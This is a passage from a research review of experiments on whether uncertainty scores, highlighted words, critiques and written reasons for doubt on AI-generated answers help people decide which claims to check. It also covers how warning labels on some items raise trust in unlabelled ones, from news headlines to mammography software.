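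The task may also explain the result. A professional who has to compare every sentence with the original will read the unmarked sentences anyway, so marks save little searching. Marks matter more to an analyst who has time to check only four of twenty claims, because the analyst relies on them to choose which sixteen to leave unchecked.

### Highlighted words and a plain disclaimer

The experiment by Bo and colleagues, from December 2024, suggests that a warning that marks specific words doesn't easily beat a general disclaimer, even though the disclaimer doesn't point to any claim. One of its four groups saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with improbable words highlighted, in strong red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. Another group saw the same advice with a fixed sentence reminding them to verify the information. The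 table shows what people did on the law school admission questions when the advice conflicted with their first answer.

| | No warning | Disclaimer | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed good advice | 66% | 71% | 52% |
| Refused bad advice | 44% | 56% | 62% |
| Ratio of good to bad advice followed | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 |

Highlighting significantly increased how often people refused bad advice. They also seemed to refuse more good advice, though that change could be due to chance. The ratio improved significantly with the disclaimer but not with highlighting. However, Bo and colleagues compared each warning only with no warning, so the study doesn't establish that the disclaimer is better than highlighting.

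The practical difference depends on how much of the advice is good. If half of it is good, these rates imply that people correctly decide whether to follow it in 55% of cases with no warning, 57% with highlighting and 63.5% with the disclaimer. If 80% is good, the figures are about 62%, 54% and 68%. Highlighting would then lead to worse decisions than no warning, because people have many more chances to reject good advice than bad.

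When people guessed how many beans were in a jar and the AI gave good advice, 47% moved almost all the way to its number without highlighting, compared with 30% with highlighting.

Highlighting had other drawbacks. People spent significantly longer on the advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful. On the law school questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. With the disclaimer, people who followed the AI gained less confidence when its advice was bad.

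This is nevertheless a poor test of whether flags can direct checks, because the researchers asked people not to use outside sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people deal with AI errors, therefore lists the study as measuring reliance but not verification. The flaw in a logical argument is also rarely in a single word. A reader who sees "most" in red learns that the model might have written something else, which is no reason to think that the conclusion doesn't follow. With nothing to look up, people could use the colours only as a general reason for doubt, which the one-sentence disclaimer also gave.

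### One score, scored steps or marked words

The study by Villavicencio and colleagues, presented in June 2026, is the only one here that includes both a score for the whole answer and marks on its parts. One of its eight yes-or-no medical questions was whether the drug spironolactone has US approval as an acne treatment. The answers came from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each of the four groups had 48 people, none with a medical occupation.

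The whole-answer score was shown as uncertainty, for example "Uncertainty: 87.0%", so a high number was a warning. The scored steps formed a diagram of arguments for and against the answer. People who saw marked words could point at any word to see its exact score and move a slider to change how many words were highlighted. The table shows the paper's statistical estimates for each group.

| | No warning | Whole-answer score | Scored steps | Marked words |
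|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answer right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Said they relied on the AI | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 63.5% |

Neither accuracy nor time taken differed significantly between the groups. With 48 people per group and eight questions each, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few points in accuracy. Each display changed other behaviour in a different way.

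People agreed with the AI more often when words were marked, although the red shading is meant as a warning. They accepted about six percentage points more of both the right answers and the wrong ones. Because the AI was right on half the questions, the two effects cancelled out. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same shifts would raise accuracy by almost five points, but only because people accepted more right and wrong answers alike.

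Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the word marks gave people local reassurance. Once a few words are red, most of a highly detailed answer may look safe, and Zhang and colleagues warn in *SPANUQ* that readers may assume unmarked text has passed a check. The result is fairly weak. It only just reached statistical significance, and the study compared three displays against no warning on ten outcomes, so one or two such results could appear by chance. Some participants said the marks guided their attention, while others called them visual noise.

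**Scored steps** left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. People searched the web in 24.7% of cases, compared with 34.2% when they saw no warning. Every version of the paper's figures also points to fewer link clicks, but the versions conflict, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The main comparison, quoted in an earlier section, gives 31.8% with scored steps and 55.7% with no warning. A later passage puts the rate with scored steps at 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which can't average 31.8%, and the results table gives 20.2% and 36.6%. One of the table's intervals for link clicks extends above 100%.

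The researchers see a risk that people will treat such a display as a substitute for checking. The figures for web searches are more consistent and less worrying. People with scored steps searched in about a third of cases when the AI was wrong, much like people with no warning, but in only about 16% when it was right. Most of the searches they skipped would therefore have been about correct answers. Link clicks seem to have fallen for wrong answers too, though those figures are less reliable.

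It is also unclear why people checked less. One passage in the paper reports higher confidence in the AI with scored steps than with no warning (3.52 against 3.24 out of 5). But the main analysis gives 3.44 against 3.58, with no significant difference, and the separate ratings for right and wrong answers match it. So there is no good evidence that the steps made people trust the AI more. People may have felt that they had read enough, since the diagram added arguments for and against the answer as well as scores. The study can't separate the effect of those arguments from the effect of the scores.

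**The whole-answer score** lowered people's confidence in their own answers, as the scored steps did, but did not significantly change agreement or checking compared with no warning. This happened even though the score would have been useful to anyone who relied on it for these questions. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, and three of the four right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. If each of these three right answers is paired with each wrong one, the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in eleven of the twelve pairs. Seven answers are too few to show much about the method.

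People made little use of the score. They accepted slightly more wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones than people without it, though both differences could be due to chance. Someone who took "Uncertainty: 87.0%" literally on a yes-or-no question would have chosen the opposite answer. Some participants wrote that they didn't understand how the system had arrived at its certainty.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found similar confusion when they interviewed eight AI users about confidence percentages. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. In a separate experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels, percentages and source indicators slightly affected how people first judged an answer, but the effect disappeared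 once people learned whether the answer was correct. That experiment measured impressions, not decisions, and none of its displays marked particular claims.

### Why accuracy stayed flat

Villavicencio and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of improvement: models often give overconfident scores, and the questions were hard. Overconfidence doesn't fit the whole-answer scores well, since three of the four wrong answers carried an uncertainty above 50%, but it could still apply to the other displays. The difficulty of the questions is a better explanation. One participant reported careful web searches and high confidence but got only half the answers right. Others found that links in the AI's answers were broken or irrelevant, and a flag can't improve people's decisions if it sends them to links like these.

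The form of the questions probably mattered as well. Each answer ran to a paragraph or two, but the decision depended on a single claim that the question already named. Someone checking whether spironolactone is approved for acne didn't need a word in red to know what to look up. A flag adds little when the overseer already knows which claim to check, as in the example of the loan that depends entirely on revenue. The study therefore barely tested what flags should do best, which is to pick out the few doubtful claims among many.

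The groups also differed in scoring method and in the look of the display, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of scoring whole answers, steps or words. The researchers reviewed the scores by hand to avoid obvious conflicts between the displays, such as a confident answer whose steps were all doubtful.

The model's age also limits the results. A newer model would make fewer errors on such questions, and its scores might separate right answers from wrong ones better or worse. People's difficulty interpreting a percentage or a word marked in red is less likely to depend on the model.

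### What marks alone have changed

The table compares the effects of marking parts of an answer with the effects of showing the same answer unmarked. It leaves out the translation study, which is mainly evidence about speed.

| What carried a mark or score | Checking | Acceptance or edits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable measurements of cars | More follow-up questions | Not reported separately | Higher on the hard comparison |
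| Code that others had changed | Not measured | More edits to the marked code | No significant difference |
| Improbable tokens in code | Not measured | No clear change | No significant difference |
| Improbable words in advice on logic questions | Not allowed | More bad advice refused | No significant difference |
| Improbable words in medical answers | No significant change | More answers accepted, right and wrong | No significant difference |
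| Reasoning steps in medical answers | Fewer web searches and link clicks | No significant change | No significant difference |

The most convincing evidence is that marks direct attention, although none of these experiments tracked where people looked. Programmers changed code more often when it was marked than when the same code was unmarked, and people asked about measurements marked in red that they would otherwise have accepted. But in both cases the marks were mostly on real errors. When the marks showed only improbable wording, programmers largely ignored them.

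People who pay more attention don't always check more. A measurement marked in red raised a question that people could answer with the search tool, while a diagram of scored arguments gave them more to read and perhaps a reason to stop there. Agreement with the AI is an even less reliable sign of checking, because highlighting improbable words made people refuse more advice in one experiment and accept more answers in another.

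Accuracy clearly improved only in the car study. There, the flags pointed to the likely error, a second question was enough to correct it, and the choice depended on the wrong figure. An overseer with a long report would need similarly good flags and sources that settle the doubt. Only one comparison directly tested scored steps and marked words against a single score for the whole answer. Neither led to significantly more accurate decisions than the single score, but the answers were short and the claim to check was already obvious.

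## Experiments that explain the doubt in words

Unlike a red mark, a sentence can explain why a claim is doubtful. However, much of the text AI systems print beside an answer supports the answer instead. "Revenue was $4 million because sales rose in both main regions" gives an analyst a reason to accept the figure, while "The filing and the press release give different revenue figures" gives a reason to check it. Researchers call both explanations, so readers can easily mistake a finding about supporting arguments for one about stated doubts.

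### Explanations that argue for the answer

In early studies, people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions. But the AI alone was even more accurate, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, so people could improve simply by accepting more of its advice.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering LSAT questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone who had AI help saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a sentence or two of reasoning for the LSAT questions.

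On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when highlighted phrases also supported the AI's answer. No explanation did significantly better than the score alone on any task, even when a person had written it or chosen the phrases. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations that supported the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, they made people more accurate even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those errors unaided and had learned to ignore the AI.

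The score stayed on the screen throughout, so the experiment shows how little an argument adds to a score, but not what people would do with the argument alone.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested arguments without any score. They gave 308 people eight factual questions that most people get wrong, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. When the answers had no links to sources, adding an explanation raised agreement from 67% to 78% for right answers and from 78% to 83% for wrong ones. It also reduced the share of people who wrote a follow-up question after seeing a wrong answer from 65% to 28%. They got no replies to these questions, so the figure measures only their interest in checking.

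*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles with a missing panel. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either written reasoning or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the model. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

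In a second experiment with similar puzzles, 100 students worked in five groups of 20. Those without AI were right 24.6% of the time. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with written reasoning, a heat map, or a list of probabilities for the possible answers. They scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Students who saw written reasoning corrected 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for those who saw probabilities, but the differences among the groups narrowly missed significance. The AI answers in those two groups also came from different models.

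### Why arguments helped on one task

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result when they gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 answered six of the ten correctly. Students in all four groups saw its answers, and three of the groups also saw additional information.

| | Answer alone | With probabilities | With an expert's explanation | With the model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
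| Followed right answers | 62.5% | 55.0% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Corrected wrong answers | 27.5% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Final answer right | 48.5% | 47.0% | 55.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's explanation accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also the only group to do better than the model alone, which scored 60%. This is the clearest gain for words over numbers among the experiments here, and the words were arguments for the model's answer.

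A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check each step of an argument about it. This fits Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. In the visual puzzles, by contrast, students had to translate sentences into shapes and positions before they could check anything.

However, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the LSAT questions, so the result is weak evidence about scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. Each group also had only 20 students. The paper gives identical test results for final accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of them is probably a mistake. The expert's explanations came from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, who had limited them to two sentences, so their length may explain part of the gap between the expert and the model.

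An argument can also help people spot a wrong answer if it contradicts itself. One question in the study by Kim and colleagues was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The chatbot wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this.

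People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 16.7% when it was consistent, and about 27% when there was no explanation. The contradiction therefore seems to have undone the harm caused by the explanation, with little sign of further benefit.

The contradictions arose naturally and appeared in only three questions, so other features of those questions could explain the difference. Readers also had to do the division themselves. A specific doubt would have stated the problem directly: "These population figures give about 50%, which does not support the answer." Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting such contradictions but did not test this.

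### Arguments against the answer

A system can also present the case against its own answer. On the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues showed some people the phrases that best supported each side. In the adaptive version, the opposing phrases appeared only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%. They compared this version to an assistant who admits doubts and argues for alternatives only when unsure.

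For each set of 50 reviews, the adaptive version presented the opposing case on 25, including seven of the eight that the AI got wrong. If each opposing case counts as a flag, flag recall was 88% and flag precision was 28%. On these 25 reviews, people who saw the opposing case agreed with the AI less often than people who saw only supporting phrases, as the researchers had intended. But their final decisions were not significantly more accurate than with the score alone, even when a person had chosen the phrases.

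Bansal and colleagues note that someone who disagrees with the AI must still know the right answer. A review takes seconds to read and everything relevant is already on the screen, so the opposing phrases could prompt a second reading but couldn't add any facts.

People nevertheless liked the adaptive version when a person had prepared it. On the beer reviews, 70% said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the score.

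Earlier work on critiques had more success, on a task where people had more to find. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, both in ordinary summaries and in ones that people had written to mislead.

A critique of a summary resembles a specific doubt because it names a possible flaw that the reader can check against the original text. But the researchers compared critiques with no critiques, so their result doesn't show that critiques are better than a score. Their participants were also looking for flaws, while an overseer has to decide whether to act on the summary. The researchers also found signs that models can leave relevant knowledge out of their critiques, so a short critique doesn't prove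 that the summary is sound.

### How a system can write reasons for its uncertainty

The approaches so far either argue about which answer is right or name a flaw. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, instead developed a method called CLUE that explains why a model is uncertain. It takes a claim and two or more pieces of evidence, and works in three steps:

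1. The model assigns a probability *P* to each of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. CLUE measures the model's uncertainty by the *entropy* of these probabilities, −Σ *P* × log *P*. This is zero when one verdict has all the probability and highest when all three are equally likely.
2. CLUE looks for pairs of phrases that the model links strongly while it processes the text, such as a date in the claim and a date in the evidence. A language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
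3. CLUE gives the three most important pairs to the original model and asks it to explain how they affect its certainty.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses examples to show a model how to explain its uncertainty. In one, a claim credits a saying about pessimists to Winston Churchill. One piece of evidence agrees, but another credits a clergyman in Cardiff. The explanation names both attributions and says that the conflict between them lowers the model's certainty, so a reader knows to check which attribution is right.

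An explanation of this kind can sound reasonable and still be wrong about what made the model uncertain. To test this, Sun and colleagues inserted adjectives and adverbs into the input and measured how much each one changed the entropy. If an explanation reflects the model's uncertainty, it should mention the words that changed the entropy most. With an ordinary prompt, the correlation between a word's effect on the entropy and its mention in the explanation was negative, from −0.03 to −0.13. With CLUE it was between 0.005 and 0.102, where 1 is perfect. CLUE was an improvement, but most of what changed the model's uncertainty still had little connection with the explanations.

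Twelve people also ranked sets of three explanations, one from an ordinary prompt and two from different versions of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first for helpfulness in 73% of cases and for overall quality in 68%. Random ranking would have put a CLUE explanation first in 67%. The results are therefore weak evidence that readers found CLUE's explanations more helpful, and almost no evidence that they thought them better overall.

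CLUE covers only uncertainty that comes from agreement or conflict in the evidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out uncertainty from insufficient evidence and from gaps in the model's knowledge. With the loan summary, it could explain that a filing and a press release give different revenue figures, but it could not report that the filing would not open.

### A percentage with and without reasons

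Warren and colleagues tested CLUE's reasons on 208 people. Participants imagined that their job was to publish verdicts on claims. They saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict of true or false and a certainty percentage. Participants could click to open two short pieces of evidence on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim.

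Everyone saw the percentage, and only the text below it differed between groups. For 69 people, this text only repeated the verdict and the percentage. Another 69 saw reasons for the verdict, and 70 saw CLUE's reasons for the uncertainty. In the table, a sound decision means using the AI's verdict when it was right or choosing more research when it was wrong. That row can be calculated from the two above it, because the AI was wrong on half the claims.

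| | Percentage only | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Sound decisions | 68.7% | 68.3% | 69.6% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Rated usefulness of the text, from 1 to 7 | 4.70 | 5.12 | 4.98 |

People who saw reasons for the uncertainty used slightly fewer wrong verdicts than people who saw only the percentage, but also slightly fewer right ones. The type of text had no significant effect on how often people used either right or wrong verdicts. The study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so giving reasons could still have a small benefit. The measure is also imperfect, because a careful publisher might do more research on a verdict that the AI gave with 31% certainty, even if the verdict was right.

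The reasons had little chance to help because Warren and colleagues balanced the claims so that the AI was wrong as often when its certainty was above 50% as when it was below. The percentage was therefore unrelated to the AI's errors, and the reasons only explained why that percentage was high or low. People still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. This design lets researchers separate people's reactions to certainty from their reactions to mistakes, but it can't show how people would use reasons attached to a reliable score.

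CLUE's text could also be hard to follow. The headline of one piece of evidence on the windmill claim denied that a professor had said windmills never repay the energy invested in them. CLUE treated the quoted words in this headline as agreement with the claim and listed them as a reason for lower certainty. The reasons given for the verdict were clearer, and explained that the claim distorted a longer quotation, which said that a windmill on a good site could repay its energy in three years or less. One participant described some of the AI's reasons for uncertainty as "very contradictory and confused". The researchers had already made small edits to the explanations, so a deployed system might do worse.

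The groups differed far more in their reading than in their decisions. People who saw only the percentage opened all the evidence much more often than those who saw either kind of reasons. The reasons quoted or summarised the evidence, so people who read them knew part of it without opening it. They skipped some of the original evidence without making clearly worse decisions. In the medical study by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw scored reasoning steps also searched the web less.

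Reading only the explanation saves time when it represents the evidence fairly, but the reader can't notice what it leaves out. Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation could be highly persuasive. Their participants found flaws partly by comparing the AI's reasoning with the evidence, which was short enough to compare easily.

Easy access to the evidence may have mattered more than the wording. The evidence about windmills was only a few sentences long and one click away on the same screen, and only three of the 208 participants never opened any evidence. In the study by Kim and colleagues, source links led to outside websites, and people clicked on them in only 22% to 28% of cases. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that a bank should show the relevant lines of a filing beside a doubt about revenue, not just link to a 200-page document.

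People may not need a warning when the evidence is this short. In trial sessions, Warren and colleagues asked participants to judge whether each claim was true. Participants tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit.

### Doubts with a suggested check

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for long answers on people who could check only a few claims. They asked 18 students to prepare AI-written background texts for a teammate, with five checks per text. The texts were biographies or explanations of historical events or scientific topics. A check could be opening a Wikipedia page or asking an AI model, for example.

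Each student worked on one text in which every sentence was labeled as having low, medium or high support. On the other text they used U-Lens, which highlights doubtful words, sentences, passages and connections between statements, and ranks them by how much they need checking. Clicking a highlight opens a card that describes the possible error (for example, one location mistaken for another), what evidence would help, and how to check it.

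| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on content without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about the checked content | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate, from 0 to 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

With U-Lens, students wasted almost no checks, finished sooner and wrote better notes about what they had checked and what remained uncertain. The difference in correct judgements could be due to chance.

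That measure understates the possible benefit, because it counts a correct judgement about a true statement the same as a recognised error. With sentence labels, students made about 3.1 correct judgements per text, so they recognised at most 3.1 errors. With U-Lens, they made about 3.6, of which at most 0.13 were about error-free content, so they recognised at least 3.5 errors. This advantage could also be due to chance in such a small study. Several of the averages are possible with 16 students but not with 18, so some results may leave out two people.

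Students also misjudged about a quarter of the errors they checked with U-Lens, so finding an error's location didn't guarantee that they recognised it. Some of the sources were weak, and students were more cautious about answers from AI models than about Wikipedia.

The ranking may have helped as much as the words. Fifteen students said U-Lens reduced their work, and several explained that they no longer had to decide which sentences to check. But 17 said the cards helped them see what was in question. One asked about the low-confidence labels, "what exactly are you questioning?" Ten said the system helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a web page, which a percentage can't do. Others found the cards too long, and students followed the main suggested action in only 43 of 90 checks. Testing a version with the same ranked highlights but no cards would show how much the explanations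 contributed.

The flags were also unusually accurate. About 92% of the items that students inspected in U-Lens contained errors, well above the precision of the flagging methods described earlier. The texts came from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and Mei and colleagues excluded texts with almost no mistakes. They also used GPT-5.4 to label the flagging system's training examples and to help build the test's list of errors. A researcher verified that list by hand, but the flags may still match it better than they would match errors in other material.

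U-Lens ranks most of its items by signals it records while the model is writing, then generates an explanation of what might be wrong. The text on a card, such as "The location may be confused," is therefore a guess and not a report of a failed check. It can lead to a useful search, but an overseer shouldn't read it as an account of the system's work.

### Doubts that a check could settle

A reason for doubt can also help an overseer judge whether a check is worth making. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from limits in an advisor's knowledge, from *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from natural variation in the outcome. In its example, an estate agent who knows rural homes gives only a broad price range for a luxury house in the city. A city agent could narrow the range if it is broad because the first agent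 lacks experience, but a second opinion may not help if similar houses sell for very different prices.

When an analyst assesses a loan, an unread filing creates epistemic uncertainty, while the chance that the borrower loses its largest customer next year is aleatoric. A single confidence score can be low for either reason, so the analyst can't tell from it whether to do more research or plan for a wider range of outcomes.

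Holstein and colleagues built two experiments on this distinction using house price estimates. One attributes the AI's uncertainty to a single source, either epistemic or aleatoric, while the other shows a separate amount for each. Both concern how much people rely on a single estimate, which is a different problem from finding a wrong claim among many.

### How near the comparisons come

The table lists the comparison in each study that comes closest to testing a specific doubt against a confidence score.

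| | Closest comparison | Main difference from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | A score, with or without the case against the answer | The score remained, and the text named no unchecked claim |
| Saunders and colleagues | Summaries with or without critiques | No group saw a score |
| Kim and colleagues | Wrong answers with consistent or contradictory explanations | Nobody saw a score or a stated doubt |
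| Cohen and colleagues | Probabilities or a written explanation | The explanation argued for the answer |
| Warren and colleagues | A percentage, with or without reasons for the uncertainty | The percentage remained, and the reasons concerned conflicting evidence |
| Mei and colleagues | Labels on every sentence or ranked doubts with explanations | No group saw one score for the whole text |
| Holstein and colleagues | Uncertainty of different kinds about a price | The doubt applied to a whole estimate |

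None of these studies compared a group that saw only a confidence score with a group that saw only a list of the claims the system had not checked. The experiment by Warren and colleagues is closest in method, because it changed the text but kept the answer, the percentage and the evidence the same. But each answer was a verdict on a single claim, so nobody had to choose which part to check. The U-Lens study is closest to the work of an overseer with a long report and little time, but it changed the size of the flags, their order and the explanations at once.

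## What happens to claims that carry no warning

If a loan summary's only warning is about the revenue figure, the analyst has to guess whether the system checked the other claims and found them correct or never checked them.

### When an unflagged claim deserves more trust

Suppose each claim in a report has a 10% chance of being false. The system examines some claims, chosen at random, catches 90% of the false ones among them and never flags a true one. If *b* is the share of claims that are false, *c* the share that the system examines and *d* the share of examined errors that it catches, then:

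P(false, given no flag) = *b* × (1 − *c* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *b* × *c* × *d*)

| Share of claims examined | Chance that an unflagged claim is false |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 8.4% |
| None | 10% |

If the system checked every claim, the analyst can reasonably skip the unflagged ones. If it checked only four of 20, the unflagged claims are almost as risky as they would be without any flags, and an analyst who assumes it checked all 20 will underestimate that risk by a factor of more than seven.

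Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) use a similar model for news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They show that a rational reader should always trust a headline somewhat more when it has no warning, whatever share of headlines the fact-checkers examined. The title refers to this extra trust, which untagged false headlines also receive.

Unlike headlines, the claims in an AI report all come from one system, so flags on some claims can be a reason to trust the rest less. Suppose a system's summaries are equally likely to be careful, with 5% of claims false, or careless, with 25% false. Before any check, a claim has a 15% chance of being false. If a perfect check of four claims flags two as false, the summary is 94% likely to be a careless one, and each unexamined claim now has a 24% chance of being false.

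### Headlines without a warning

Pennycook and colleagues tested the effect on 5,271 people, who rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For one group, six of the false headlines had a small tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the rating of a false headline by 0.032. Ratings of untagged headlines, true or false, were 0.011 higher than ratings of the same headlines in a group that saw no tags. Both effects are small, but the increase was about a third as large as the decrease.

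In a second study, 1,568 people decided which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. The warning was now the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and it appeared on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true ones. The researchers told everyone that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and explained what a missing stamp meant.

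| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True headline, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When the only stamps were "FALSE", people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. People who saw only "FALSE" stamps may have assumed that unstamped headlines had passed a check. In that group, 38.3% said they thought so, compared with 16.0% in the group that saw both stamps.

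The extra trust in unstamped headlines was justified on average. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all headlines. The extra trust was harmful only for the four that were false. Across all 16 false headlines, sharing fell from 29.8% to about 21% with "FALSE" stamps alone, and to 17% with both kinds of stamp.

The net effect of warnings depends on what proportion of false items carry one. If the effects on false headlines stayed the same size as in the first study, warnings would increase average belief in false headlines when they covered fewer than about 26% of them. For sharing, the equivalent threshold from the second study is about 32%. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that the effect on untagged headlines may shrink if readers believe that most headlines go unchecked.

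These results also give a rough idea of how much flags reduce suspicion of unflagged claims. People declined to share 70.2% of the false headlines when there were no stamps, and 63.8% of the unstamped false ones when others were stamped, a relative fall of 9%. If an overseer's suspicion fell by the same proportion, the break-even recall in the example of 20 claims and four checks would rise only from 20% to about 23%. But declining to share a headline is a poor proxy for noticing a wrong figure in a report.

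### Attempts to find the effect again

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) found no significant effect on untagged headlines in a study of 2,994 people. Yet its estimates for untagged false headlines were rises of 0.02 and 0.04 on a four-point scale, close to Pennycook and colleagues' first result, which amounts to 0.03 on that scale. The study was too small to detect an effect of that size, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding.

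It also tested a general warning about misleading articles, which lowered belief in true headlines by 0.12 points and in false ones by 0.08. A general warning doesn't single out particular claims, so it avoids implying that the others are safe, but it can reduce trust in true claims as much as in false ones.

Later studies labelled AI-generated material instead of false stories. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Labels on three of those six images reduced belief that the events shown had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations, while belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057. The rise was statistically clear for genuine photographs but not for unlabelled AI images, so there is little sign that the labels made people more likely to believe the unlabelled AI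 images.

Two larger experiments with 11,044 people, in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, also found that labelling some items made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. By contrast, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either of its two studies, and *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this effect for political images. Together, these results suggest a real but small effect that experiments of ordinary size can easily miss.

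An overseer's reaction to an AI report could be stronger or weaker than the reactions in the headline experiments. Many readers already have opinions about political headlines, while an analyst may have no idea how many staff a company employs and so depends more on the labels. The experiments also asked people to judge every headline. An analyst with little time may skip an unflagged claim, and then it hardly matters how accurate they would have rated it.

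### Cancers that the software did not mark

Reading mammograms is closer to an overseer's work, because the reader has to search for something that may not be there. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 trained readers 60 sets of mammograms with the software's output. Thirty of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers had chosen those 30 so that the software was wrong on half of them. Nineteen other readers then judged the same cases without the software.

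The readers who had the software's help found a significantly smaller share of the cancers. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Alberdi and colleagues (2005) explain in *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* that in some of the missed cases, the software had marked other areas. A loan summary can fail in the same way if it flags a correct debt figure and leaves a wrong staff number unmarked.

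The comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers added the second group afterwards to explain unexpected results from the first, so the two groups of readers may have differed in skill. The software also failed far more often on this set than it normally would, so the study shows how a missing mark can affect readers but not whether the software does harm overall.

The result was better in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, in which 19 radiologists read 120 earlier mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer was found only after a negative screening. The software correctly marked 16 of those 31 cancers. The radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of readings with the software and 32.2% without it. They also recalled more of the women without cancer, 23.9% compared with 16.9%. If marks cover enough of what people overlook, the gain can outweigh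 any loss on unmarked cases.

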